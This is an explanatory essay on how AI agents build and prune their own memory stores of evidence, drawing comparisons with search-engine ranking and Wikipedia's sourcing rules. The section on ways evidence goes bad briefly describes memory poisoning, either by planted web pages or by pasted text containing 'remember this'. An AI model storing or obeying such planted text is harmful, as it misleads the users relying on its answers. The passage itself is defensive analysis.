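# Risks when AI agents decide what counts as their own trusted evidence

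## How an agent comes to choose its own evidence

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and files. Much of what it tells its users is based on material outside the model. Some comes from sources, meaning the documents, sites and feeds that the agent consults. The rest comes from the agent's own records, meaning the notes, past attempts and rules that it saved in a memory store during earlier tasks and rereads in later sessions. People used to choose nearly all of this material, but agents now do much of the choosing through curation, which means adding, ranking, rewriting and deleting items. What an agent keeps affects its later conclusions, and those conclusions affect what it keeps next.

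### One cycle, from search to deletion

In an invented example, a town's housing office uses an agent to answer questions about heat-pump grants. A resident asks whether a household with an income of 85,000 dollars qualifies. The agent runs a search, gets about forty results and opens five. One is the grant programme's own page, which lists the current income limit of 90,000 dollars deep inside a table. Another is a blog by a firm that installs heat pumps, which gives last year's limit of 80,000 dollars in its first line. The agent misses the table, uses the blog's figure and wrongly tells the resident that the household doesn't qualify.

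The agent then writes two records. One gives the limit as 80,000 dollars and describes the blog as clear and dependable, while the other describes the programme page as long and hard to use. Nobody has told the agent that its answer was wrong, and it rates how useful each record will be later, giving the first nine out of ten and the second three. This rating is a self-grade, a score that an agent (or a closely related model) gives the agent's own work.

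A week later, a household with 83,000 dollars asks the same question. The agent uses retrieval, in which software picks a few sources or records and gives them to the model before it answers, rather than rereading its whole store. The nine-out-of-ten record ranks first by relevance score, the number that decides which items get retrieved or kept. To be careful, the agent also opens the blog, which agrees with the record because the record came from the blog. The agent then writes a third record, "limit confirmed in two places." At the end of the month the store is nearly full, and the agent deletes the low-scoring items, including its only pointer to the programme page.

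Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, puts the cycle into two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

In the first equation, the model $\pi_\theta$ produces an action $a_t$ from the new input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$ and what the retrieval step $R$ returns from the memory store $M_t$. In the second, an update step $U$ builds the next version of the store from the old one, the input, the action, the result $o_t$ from the environment and any reward-like signal $r_t$. In a well-designed system, $U$ summarizes, removes duplicates, sets priorities, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes entries, rather than only appending new ones. The two equations form a feedback loop because the store affects the action and the action affects the store. Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for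 many steps downstream".

Much depends on the relevance score. In a common design, the score combines recency, importance and relevance to the matter at hand. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) traces this design to Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment with a simulated town. None of the three measures truth. The housing agent's false record scores well on all of them because it is a week old, has a high rating and is exactly on topic. *Selective Forgetting* also notes that most work on agent memory has focused on writing and reading, and much less on principled ways to remove things. That gap matters because a bad deletion leaves little behind for anyone to notice.

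### What changes when the agent can write to the shelf

Retrieval is older than agent memory. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers using documents that a search step fetches. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, describe classical RAG as access to static knowledge, such as manuals or statutes that people have assembled. An agent's memory, by contrast, keeps taking in information that the agent's own actions produced. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction has blurred, since newer RAG systems update their material as they run. A useful test for agent memory is whether the agent can write to the store it reads from.

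Coding agents show both arrangements, sometimes in one product. Several of the thirteen open-source agents in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) load user-written project instructions. The study does not count these as memory, because the agent never writes or updates them. Five of the thirteen have persistent memory, and another five treat every task as independent. Among larger commercial systems, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness Engineering* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a pipeline for memory that the agent maintains across sessions.

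An agent's behaviour can change while its underlying model stays the same. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output, are the $\theta$ in Du's first equation, and the second equation does not change them. Two copies of one model may still answer the same question differently if they have different stores. A test of the model before release therefore covers only part of what the housing office will be using in six months. A fixed library is easier to approve because a person can read it first, whereas most of the contents of a store that the agent writes do not exist yet on the day of approval.

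Du distinguishes three designs that leave people different amounts of control. Under heuristic control, developers write rules, such as deleting records after a set number of days, and the rules determine what happens to each item. Under prompted self-control, the model has tools for managing its memory and decides when to use them. Under learned control, developers train the model to store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard records, rewarding it for results. The model's weights change during this training, but not as records accumulate afterwards.

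Users seem to do little of the choosing. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 80 people donated their ChatGPT histories, and researchers found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of them. Users had initiated 4.1% of the entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same share in a larger sample, where users directly commanded 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates and the system made the rest on its own. Both papers counted notes that a chatbot keeps from conversations, which is narrower than a research agent's choice of sources. The counts show that the system wrote most of the notes on its own, but not how many were accurate.

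### Why people want agents to do this

The most obvious reason to let an agent choose its own evidence is that fixed lists of trusted sources go stale. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives a similar example of a user who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore and still gets advice for Singapore long after flying home. If someone at the housing office had drawn up a reading list last year, it might well have included a leaflet with the 80,000-dollar limit, and the leaflet would have stayed on the list until somebody found time to check it, whereas an agent can check every night.

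Keeping everything in the context window, the text a model can take in at once, doesn't work either, because a long-running agent's raw log outgrows it. Bigger windows delay the problem, but Du notes that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material at either end. Developers often respond by having the model summarize the log repeatedly, which can lose important details. Du imagines an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have gone through at least three rounds of summary, and a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may have been lost. Du recommends keeping the full raw records outside the window. Unless there are only a few records, software will usually select which ones the model sees.

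Memory also improves results, at least on long tasks. In the MemoryArena test, later tasks depend on what happened in earlier sessions. Du reports that task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent that actively managed its memory was replaced with one that relied on a long context alone. Some gap is expected on such a test, but the size of this one is impressive. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent chose its records better than a competent person would have.

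Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, is a more instructive success. It stores working routines as program code, and it moved through the game's technology tree 15.3 times as fast as earlier Minecraft agents. Voyager can verify each routine before storing it because the game shows whether the code works. For example, code for crafting a pickaxe either produces a pickaxe or fails. The housing agent's note about income limits was never tested in this way.

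By late 2026, this kind of memory is common. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) describes long-term memory as a standard feature of commercial assistants, on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika. *PromptPET* (2026) adds web-browsing agents and general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw to the list. Some of these systems also tidy their stored memories between sessions without the user asking. ChatGPT does this, and Anthropic offers it to developers under the name "dreaming" (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

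### Three ways the evidence can go bad

Suppose the housing office discovers that its agent has been turning away people who qualify. The right response depends on how the agent's evidence store went wrong.

An outsider can plant evidence. For example, a competitor might publish a page with a false limit, written so that agents will find it and believe it. Evidence can also be planted without anyone intending harm. Jarin and colleagues point out that people paste emails and documents into an assistant for one quick job, and that a phrase such as "remember this" in the pasted text can lead the assistant to store things its user never meant it to keep. It helps to record each item's provenance (who or what produced it, when and from what) and to restrict what outside text can write into the agent's store.

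*The agent made an honest mistake and used it again.* In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) stress that agents' fabrications and misjudgements often arise within the agent's own processing and can spread and accumulate over many steps. In their formal model, the agent updates its memory after each action and then updates its beliefs from that memory, so a misreading at one step can become a premise at the next. A filter for attacks would miss such an error because there is no attacker, and accurate provenance would show only that the agent wrote the note. The office needs an outside check, meaning one whose errors do not depend on the agent's own beliefs, such as opening the programme's table. Asking the same model whether its note seems right would probably not be enough, since it may repeat the misreading.

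*The score rewarded something other than truth.* Perhaps the agent favours pages that give short answers, records it has used often (OpenClaw's scoring takes use into account), or notes that led to answers people liked. This can do damage even if every record is true. An agent could fill its store with accurate items from installers' blogs and still have a poor picture of the grant programme, because the long official documents kept scoring lower. Checking records one at a time will not reveal the problem, so someone has to look for what is missing and then change the score, ideally by tying it to a real outcome such as whether the applications went through.

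In practice, the causes combine. A planted page that is short and on topic will also score well in retrieval. Once the agent restates the page's claim in a note, the agent is the note's author. Unless the record keeps a link to the original page, the attack will look like an unintentional mistake by the agent.

### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse, probably the best-known way that AI systems degrade on their own output, is a different process. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a degeneration across generations of models, in which data produced by one generation pollutes the training set of the next. Rare cases disappear first, partly because a limited sample can miss them. If a model generates 1,000 samples, something with a probability of one in 5,000 will appear 0.2 times on average.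 It will most likely be absent, and the next model then won't learn it. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on text from its predecessors, performance fell, but keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor degradation.

Researchers disagree about how much model collapse threatens real systems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They argue that many prominent results assume developers discard all earlier data after every round, which leading laboratories do not do. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously.

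That dispute doesn't apply to the housing agent, because nobody retrains it. Its errors are in the store, where a false record can affect the very next answer, whereas model collapse needs a new generation of models. The errors also usually reach fewer people, because the store serves one office, while a retrained model's errors can reach all its users. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. By contrast, a clerk who finds the 80,000-dollar record can delete it in a moment, but would also have to find the third record, which reports the limit as confirmed, and restore the pointer to the programme page.

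## Web search: ranking pages by links, clicks and agreement

Search engines had the housing agent's problem long before agents did. An engine has to pick a handful of pages out of billions, usually with no direct way to tell which are accurate. Engineers have therefore used stand-ins for accuracy, such as the links to a page, the clicks it gets from searchers, and the agreement between its claims and those on other pages. These stand-ins are informative, but they also depend on earlier rankings, because people link to, click on and copy what a search engine has already shown them.

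### Links

PageRank, the formula that Google made the core of its early search engine, treats a link as a recommendation. A page scores well if many pages link to it, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, write the score of a page $p$ with incoming links from pages $p_1$ to $p_m$ as

$$PR(p) = d + (1-d)\left[\frac{PR(p_1)}{c_1} + \dots + \frac{PR(p_m)}{c_m}\right]$$

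Here $c_j$ is the number of links going out of page $p_j$, so a page contributes equally to the score of each page it links to. The constant $d$ is the chance, at each step, that a reader following links jumps to a random page instead. If the reader continued forever, a page's share of the visits would be its score divided by the total number of pages.

Each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, so the engine calculates them in repeated rounds. It gives every page a score of 1, applies the formula to all of them, puts the new scores back into the formula and repeats until the scores stop changing.

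Suppose the web has three pages about heat-pump grants. A newspaper article and the installer's blog each link only to the grant programme's page, and the programme's page links only to the newspaper article. Let $d$ be 0.2. After one round, the programme page scores 1.8, the newspaper 1.0 and the blog 0.2. After two rounds, they score 1.16, 1.64 and 0.2, and the scores settle at 1.44, 1.36 and 0.20. The newspaper scores nearly as high as the programme page with a single incoming link, because that link comes from the top-scoring page. No page links to the blog, so it stays at the minimum.

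The installer now builds a link farm, a set of pages that exist only to link to the page they promote. He puts up ten empty pages that each link to his blog. He also replaces the blog's link to the programme page with links back to the ten pages. The blog's score $B$ then satisfies $B = 0.2 + 0.8\,(10 \times 0.2 + 0.8B)$, which gives $B = 5$.

| Page | Score before the farm | Score after the farm |
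|---|---|---|
| Grant programme | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Installer's blog | 0.20 | 5.00 |
| Each farm page | none | 0.60 |

The blog now scores five times as high as the programme page, though no reader has recommended it. Each empty page in the link farm automatically gets a score of 0.2, and the farm's links pass those scores to the blog and back again.

Honest people can also distort search rankings, though less severely than deliberate manipulation does. Cho and Roy describe how more people discover a page at the top of the results, and some of them link to it, which keeps it at the top. For example, someone writing about heat pumps searches for a page to cite and links to the top result. A better page on the fifth screen of results gets no link because the writer never saw it.

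PageRank is still in use. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its September opinion on remedies in the government's antitrust case against Google, calls it a key quality signal. The opinion also quotes an exhibit that describes PageRank as "a single signal relating to distance from a known good source". This differs from the original formula and is harder for the installer to manipulate. If distance starts from pages that Google already trusts, ten empty pages don't get any closer to a trusted page by linking to each other. He would need a link from a trusted page or from one of its neighbours. A lot now depends on who picks the known good sources.

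### Clicks

Only people who write web pages can create links, but anyone who searches can click on a result. Witnesses in the antitrust case described in detail how Google uses those clicks. Its Navboost system counts how often people clicked on each page after typing a given query, and one witness described it as "just a giant table". A larger log called Glue also covers other features on the results page, such as maps and images, and records things like hovering and time spent. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of this data, as much as Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would receive in more than 17 years.

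User data also affects how often Google revisits a page. According to the court, popularity and quality signals help determine how frequently its crawler, the software that fetches pages, returns to each one. If an obscure page corrects an error, Google may therefore take longer to pick up the correction.

Search companies can also benefit from a feedback loop, in which an engine with more users collects more clicks, improves its results and attracts more users. The court found that Google's exclusive distribution agreements had unlawfully amplified this effect. It ordered Google to share some of its click data with qualified competitors, but not its popularity and quality scores. Privacy protection may remove much of the shared data. One common technique, k-anonymity, releases a query only if enough people have entered it, and an expert testified that Google's filters had removed 99% of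 queries from a similar disclosure in Europe. Smaller engines most need help with rare queries, which are also the hardest to share safely.

The appeals court may change or overturn the ruling. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia worked through the details of the judgment in its December *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Google then appealed and asked for a hold on the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice also appealed, in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

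Whoever holds the clicks has to deal with position bias, the tendency of people to click on results near the top because those are the ones they see. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a simple model of it:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen at this position}) \times P(\text{click if seen})$$

If two equally good results appear in 100 searches, all 100 people might see the top one while only 20 see the lower one. If half of those who see each result click on it, the top result gets 50 clicks and the lower one gets 10. An engine that ranks by raw clicks would rate the top result five times as good and keep it on top, and next month's clicks would seem to confirm that rating. Dividing each count by the result's chance of being seen corrects the error, since 50 divided by 1.0 and 10 divided by 0.2 are both 50.

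The bias can hide a better page as well as an equal one. If 80% of the people who saw the lower result clicked on it, it would still get only 16 clicks, compared with 50 for the higher result. After the correction, it would lead 80 to 50.

To apply this, an engine needs to know how likely people are to see each position. Joachims and colleagues measured this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, before showing a list of results, the software swapped the top article with the one at a random position among the first 21. Moving an article down doesn't make it less relevant, so a fall in its click rate shows how much less often people look at the lower position. For example, if 30% of searchers clicked an article at the top and 6% clicked it at position eight, then people see position eight about a fifth as often as the top. In the experiment, people saw the least-seen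 position about 12% as often as the top one.

The researchers then trained a new ranking on about 7,200 ordinary clicks from 21 days of use, and it significantly outperformed the site's existing hand-tuned ranking. They also ran simulations in which they knew the right answers. A ranker trained on uncorrected clicks hardly improved as its data grew, and even five times as much data had no effect, so more feedback did not remove the bias. The corrected ranker kept improving until it performed nearly as well as one trained on complete human ratings.

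The correction can make the numbers unstable. When only 1% of people see a result, a single accidental click counts as 100. In the simulations with little data, the uncorrected ranker did better, although limiting how much any one click could count narrowed the gap. The basic model also leaves out trust bias, where people think better of a result because it is at the top. And the correction can't score a page that nobody ever sees, because both its clicks and its chance of being seen are zero.

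### Agreement between sources

Links and clicks measure what people do with a page. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) proposed judging a page by whether its facts are correct. The researchers, who worked at Google, used software to extract 2.8 billion facts from the web and estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. A page with few false facts gets a high score even if it has few links. People checked a subset of the results by hand and found that the method worked.

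Extraction software also makes its own mistakes. It might read last year's column in a table and extract the wrong income limit. Dong and colleagues built a model that tries to separate errors made by the software from errors on the page. The housing agent didn't separate the two when it marked the programme page down for its own misreading.

The other difficulty is that nobody has a list of 2.8 billion correct answers, so the method has to work out which facts are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. It rates a source as more reliable if its claims seem true, and a claim as more likely to be true if reliable sources make it. This is sensible if the sources are independent, since five people who separately measured a table and got the same length are probably right.

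Copying breaks it. Suppose three websites give the grant's income limit as 80,000 dollars and two give the correct 90,000. In a much simplified version of the calculation, each site starts out with an 80% chance of being right, and those are the only two possible answers. A site is then four times as likely to give the true figure as the false one. Three votes for 80,000 and two for 90,000 leave a net advantage of one vote, so the odds favour the false figure by four to one:

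$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^3 \times 0.8^2} = 4$$

The software now gives the false figure an 80% chance of being true. If it then rates each site by how likely its claim is to be true, the three wrong sites keep their 80% rating and the two right ones drop to 20%. Repeating the calculation with those ratings gives odds of 1,024 to one in favor of the false figure, even though the software has received no new evidence.

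In fact, the three sites copied one another, so they amount to one source. Counting them once, the odds are four to one in favour of 90,000. Everything hinges on whether the software knows about the copying. (A real system would look at many claims per site, so one grant limit would not ruin anyone's rating. But a site that copies wholesale gains a supporting vote on every claim it copies.)

Shared mistakes are the best clue that sites have a common origin. Independent sites often agree on a correct figure because it is correct, so agreement on true facts is weak evidence of copying. If three sites print the same wrong telephone number, however, they very likely share a source. Rewording makes the source harder to spot, and AI has made rewording nearly effortless, including for pages that people write in the hope that AI systems will cite them.

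Some facts can be checked directly with the source, without counting links, clicks or pages that agree. According to the court's opinion, Google gets some shops' opening hours from the shops themselves. A shop knows when it opens, so its answer should outweigh a hundred directories that repeat an old timetable. The housing agent could also have answered its question by asking the programme.

### How far do popular pages pull ahead?

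If popular pages attract attention that makes them more popular, search should gradually concentrate attention on a few big sites. Cho and Roy looked for signs of this by downloading 154 websites twice, seven months apart. They sorted about 7.8 million pages into ten groups by their number of incoming links and counted the links each group gained. The top 20% of pages received more than 70% of the new links, while the bottom 60% received almost none.

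That gap is striking, but it doesn't show that search engines caused it, because well-known pages would probably gain more links than unknown ones even if everyone found them by word of mouth. Cho and Roy recognized this. They couldn't test the effect by taking search engines away from people, so they compared two mathematical models.

In their first model, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity. In the second, people only use a search engine. Old query logs suggested that the chance of a click falls with a result's rank $R$ roughly as $R^{-3/2}$, and a large sample of the web suggested that rank depends on popularity $P$ in the same way, as $P^{-3/2}$. Putting the two together gives

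$$\text{visits} \propto \left(P^{-3/2}\right)^{-3/2} = P^{9/4}$$

A page that 90% of people like would then get 140 times the visits of a page that 10% like, compared with nine times if people only followed links. Cho and Roy also imagined an excellent new page that only one in 100 million people knew and liked at first. It took under 25 units of time to become popular through links alone and 1,650 through search, or 66 times as long.

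The model's weak point is its assumption that the search engine returns the same pages in the same order every time, ranked only by popularity. Cho and Roy defended this as a description of what happens within a single query, such as "XML", but people type many different queries.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, checked the prediction against actual traffic. For 28,164 sites, they compared the number of incoming links, taken from Yahoo, with three months of visits, taken from Alexa, a company that tracked the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links should get ten times the visits. Models of the kind Cho and Roy used predict between 63 and 178 times the visits. Over the part of the data that fits a simple curve, the actual figure was about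 six times.

So traffic was less concentrated than either model implied. Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues wrote in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, an earlier version of the work, that this result contradicted their intuition.

Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that most queries are specific. Someone who searches for heat-pump grants in a small town gets a short list of results that leaves out most of the web's most popular sites. A page with few links can rank first because it has little competition. When the researchers added the actual variation in the number of results per query to their model, it matched the traffic data closely over four orders of magnitude.

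The traffic study is better evidence about the size of the effect, since it measured what the earlier paper had to assume. But it doesn't prove that search evens out traffic across the web. It compared sites during one period rather than following them over time, its toolbar users may not have been typical, and Fortunato and colleagues mention other possible explanations, such as people preferring to link to pages that search engines don't already put first. Both papers also predate the deep-learning models that now help Google rank pages. The figure of 66 looks far too high for the web as a whole, but the loop behind it is real and should be strongest where people keep asking the same question and getting the same list.

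An agent at a housing office is in nearly that position because it answers questions about the same few grants all year. Small websites had some protection in 2006 because millions of people wanted different things, but the questions a specialized agent gets vary very little.

### Spam rules, random exploration and human raters

Search companies have tried to weaken these loops in several ways, the simplest of which is to remove junk before ranking. Google's crawler deals with trillions of pages, many of them spam or duplicates. Google scores crawled pages and tries to keep the worthless ones out of its index, the database from which it draws results. Removing duplicates helps it reduce a trillion links to the 100 billion pages it considers for indexing. The court thought the spam scores valuable enough to include in the data that Google must share, and the head of DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival,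 testified that his company would use them immediately.

Spam rules work against known tricks. A link farm of ten empty pages is easy to catch, but one made of ten plausible articles is harder. Wrongly excluding a good page is a harder mistake to discover than letting spam through, because searchers never see the page and so the click data contains no evidence of the error.

In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues point out that popularity is a poor measure of a new page's quality, because hardly anyone has visited the page yet. They argue for making rankings partly random, so that little-known pages sometimes get a chance to be seen.

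The chance of showing an unknown page can be small. Suppose a query comes in 10,000 times a month and the engine puts an unknown page in second place for 1% of those searches. If all 100 people see it and 50 click, the page is attractive, even allowing for luck. If only three click, the engine can drop it, and the other 9,900 searches were never affected. Cho and Roy's model suggests that a brief push could matter a great deal, since their excellent page went unnoticed for almost all of its 1,650 units of time and then became popular nearly at once.

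Randomized rankings give some people worse results. Joachims and colleagues consider this a real drawback, so they used random swaps only in a short pilot and learned the ranking from ordinary clicks. Exploration also can't reach pages the engine has never found. At the antitrust trial, an OpenAI witness described the company's goal of answering 80% of ChatGPT's queries from its own index. The witness said the remaining 20% is much harder because it depends on obscure sources, and "we may not know that they even exist".

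Google has human raters score search results to measure their quality. Because these scores don't come from searchers, in principle they give engineers an outside check on a change to the ranking. If clicks rise because the new results have catchier titles, a rater who reads the pages can notice that they are worse.

Google's raters judge its search rankings, but the court found that their scores also help train RankEmbed, one of the models that rank pages. There are good reasons to use the scores this way, since RankEmbed uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed, gives better results and is especially helpful on unusual queries. But once a model has learned from raters' scores, high scores from similar raters are weaker evidence that its rankings are good, because the model may have learned the raters' habits along with their good judgement. A company that wants an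 independent measurement has to keep some ratings out of training.

Raters have limits even when a company keeps them separate. Joachims and colleagues note that nobody can judge every page, so raters usually see only the most promising ones, and researchers treat the rest as irrelevant. The existing system influences which pages look promising. Raters also have to guess what someone else meant by a two-word query.

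### What an agent could borrow

Some of these methods don't need data from many people. The housing office could give its agent a short list of known good sources, starting with the programme's own page, and have it prefer sources that those pages link to. The agent could also group pages that share wording or unusual errors and count each group once. Recording where each note came from would be enough to stop it from counting the blog twice.

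The agent could also explore, by occasionally opening a result it would normally skip or rereading a low-rated record before deleting it. This would eventually bring it back to the programme page. But if the agent judged the page by what it already believed, it would compare the page's limit of 90,000 dollars with two notes giving 80,000 and mark the page down again. Exploration only helps if the new source is judged by an outside check, such as a phone call to the programme.

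The office can also copy the raters on a small scale. A clerk could write 50 questions, take the answers from official documents and test the agent on them every month. The questions and answers would have to stay out of the agent's memory store, or the agent could do well by remembering them while still giving residents wrong answers to other questions.

Correcting for position bias carries over only partly to agents. An agent's software can log exactly which results it opened, so nobody needs to estimate what it saw. The same log would help with memory scores that count how often an agent uses a record, since an agent can't use a record that retrieval never returns. But web clicks come from many people judging independently, so thousands of them can cancel out individual mistakes, whereas an agent's decisions to rely on a page all reflect its own judgement. Dividing by a page's chance of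 being seen corrects for low exposure, but not for an agent that misunderstands the page every time.

Running more copies of the agent wouldn't supply the independent judgments that a search engine gets from the public. A thousand copies of one model may well misread the same table in the same way, so their agreement would be little better as evidence than agreement among the three websites that copied one another. Residents could supply some of the independent evidence, especially those who were told they didn't qualify but applied anyway and got the grant. But the office would first have to find out about them, and it couldn't get this evidence from the residents who never applied, who are the most likely to have believed the agent.

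## Wikipedia: public rules for which sources to trust

The volunteers who edit English Wikipedia debate in public which sources to trust, write down their conclusions and let anyone reopen the question later. The process is slow and often bad-tempered, but anyone who wonders why editors distrust a particular newspaper can read the whole debate. Search companies, by contrast, estimate trust from what millions of people do and keep most of the resulting scores private, so a website's owner can't look up the full reasons for a drop in Google's rankings.

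### From a disputed footnote to a blacklist

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires editors to have a reliable published source for a fact, even if they are certain of it, so that readers can check it. A separate guideline defines a reliable source, roughly, as an independent publisher with a reputation for accuracy.

Suppose an editor writes in an article on heat-pump grants that the income limit is $80,000, and cites an installer's blog. A second editor deletes the sentence because the blog's owner sells heat pumps. They argue on the article's talk page without reaching agreement. Either editor can then go to the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum, and explain what the blog is meant to support. Other editors reply with examples of the blog's errors or corrections. To restrict a source across the encyclopedia, an editor invites the wider community to a more formal discussion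 called a request for comment (RfC).

An editor who stayed out of the argument then closes it with a written summary. According to *Who decides when a source is reliable?* (2026), a short guide by the company Notabilias, the closer weighs the arguments rather than counting votes. One editor who lists six wrong figures on the blog should therefore matter more than ten who dislike salesmen. This gives closers a good deal of power, although everyone can read the discussion and check whether the summary matches it.

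When Wikipedia editors repeatedly argue about whether a source is reliable, they add it to *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, a list they started in 2018. The list summarizes past discussions and is not a policy. It covers only these sources, so a missing entry is no evidence for or against a source.

| Grade | What editors can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally cite it | *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Guardian*, Al Jazeera |
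| No consensus | Decide case by case | *National Review*, *Salon*, *China Daily* |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for facts about living people | The Federalist, Daily Kos, Amazon user reviews |
| Deprecated | Cite it only in rare cases, such as for its own opinions | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, *The Epoch Times* |
| Blacklisted | Add no links without special permission | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

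A source can have different grades for different subjects. The *New York Post* is in the middle category for entertainment and generally unreliable for everything else. Grades can also change. In 2010 editors judged Fox News biased but generally reliable, reasoning that an outlet can have strong politics and still check its facts. In 2020 they withdrew that grade for politics and science, partly because of the channel's pandemic coverage. They put it in the middle category for those subjects in 2022, and by June 2024 they had lowered it to generally unreliable. That grade doesn't apply to local Fox stations.

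Software does part of the enforcement. According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, a bot typically reverts links to a deprecated source added by unregistered users or accounts less than seven days old. People with older accounts see a warning from an edit filter, a program that checks changes before Wikipedia saves them. They can cancel the edit or dismiss the warning and save it anyway. The spam blacklist is stricter, because the software blocks any edit that contains a blacklisted link. Editors mainly use it against spam and persistent abuse, and many deprecated sources aren't on it.

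### The *Daily Mail* ruling

Wikipedia editors deprecated their first source, the British tabloid *Daily Mail*, in February 2017. Supporters of the restriction pointed to the paper's "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents answered that it was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past. The supporters won, but the closing summary recorded the opponents' point about the paper's past reliability, and editors can still use old *Mail* articles in a historical context.

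Since the ruling, editors have generally not been allowed to cite the *Mail* for facts, especially where a better source exists. Coverage in the *Mail* also no longer helps to show that a subject deserves an article. Under the rules for deprecated sources, if the *Mail* has a story that no better source carries, editors may reasonably assume that the story is wrong. This assumption is sensible for a paper with a record of fabrication, but it also means that a true exclusive doesn't improve the paper's standing until someone else confirms it.

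*The Times* argued in an editorial that the decision reflected dislike of the *Mail*'s opinions more than concern for accuracy. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, backed the editors and said the *Mail* had run stories that weren't true. The wording of the summary gives the objection some support, because it cites the *Mail*'s reputation, which is second-hand evidence. Comparing the number of errors in the *Mail* with the number in rival papers would have answered the objection better.

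Editors challenged the ruling in a second RfC and reaffirmed it in 2019. They held a third RfC in 2020, and that November they also deprecated the *Mail*'s sister paper, the *Mail on Sunday*. Wikipedia's entry for the *Mail* lists 54 other discussions, the latest in 2024. One purpose of deprecation is to spare editors from repeating the same argument, and in this case it has only partly worked.

Wikipedia already had thousands of citations to the *Mail* in 2017. The closers left them in place and encouraged volunteers to review them, replacing them where appropriate. Editors are still supposed to check each old citation individually, because bulk deletion would also remove the acceptable ones. Even so, Aitolkyn Baigutanova and colleagues reported in 2023 that the median survival time of citations to a source fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted it.

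The entry for the *Mail* contains two warnings that a simple table of good and bad websites could easily omit. Editors don't trust the *Mail*'s own site as a record of what the paper printed, so old articles need to come from another source. The address dailymail.com also used to belong to an unrelated American newspaper, the *Charleston Daily Mail*. Wikipedia still has some links to that paper, which a rule based only on the address would reject.

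In 2026 editors were much stricter with archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages. Wikipedia used it to keep footnotes working after the original pages disappeared. Editors opened a request for comment (RfC) because somebody had used the site to direct an attack on a blog. During the discussion, they discovered that the archive had altered some of its saved pages to insert the blogger's name. The closing statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Blacklists Archive.today, Starts Removing 695,000 Archive Links*, called for immediate deprecation and the removal of every link. More than 200 editors took part, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's own newspaper. The original complaint was not about accuracy, and the tampering was found only after many people looked closely at the site.

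### When Wikipedia becomes its own source

Editors can't cite one Wikipedia article as evidence for another. The ban also covers Wikipedia in other languages, websites that copy its articles and publications that rely on it. An editor who finds a useful fact in another article has to follow the footnote, check that the original source supports the fact and cite that source. The rule is meant to prevent circular citation, in which the support for a claim traces back to the claim itself.

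The rule works when editors can see that a source copied Wikipedia. In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word "citogenesis" for cases where they can't. Someone adds an invented fact to a Wikipedia article, a hurried journalist repeats it without naming the source, and an editor then cites the journalist as proof.

Eric Randall told one such story in *The New Yorker* in 2014. Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, had mistaken some coatis, which are relatives of the raccoon, for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. In July 2008 he edited Wikipedia's article on coatis to say that people also called the animal a "Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source, because he had made the name up. About a year later he searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites. It then appeared in the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and by 2014 the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph*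 story for the nickname.

An editor who followed the rules could easily have added that last footnote. The *Telegraph* is a national newspaper with the top grade on the perennial sources list, and its story didn't mention Wikipedia. The clue was that Randall found no use of the phrase before Breves's edit. Anyone can check a suspicious fact the same way, by looking for a source older than its first appearance in the article. The check is less reliable for a claim that might have been in print for decades before anyone put it online.

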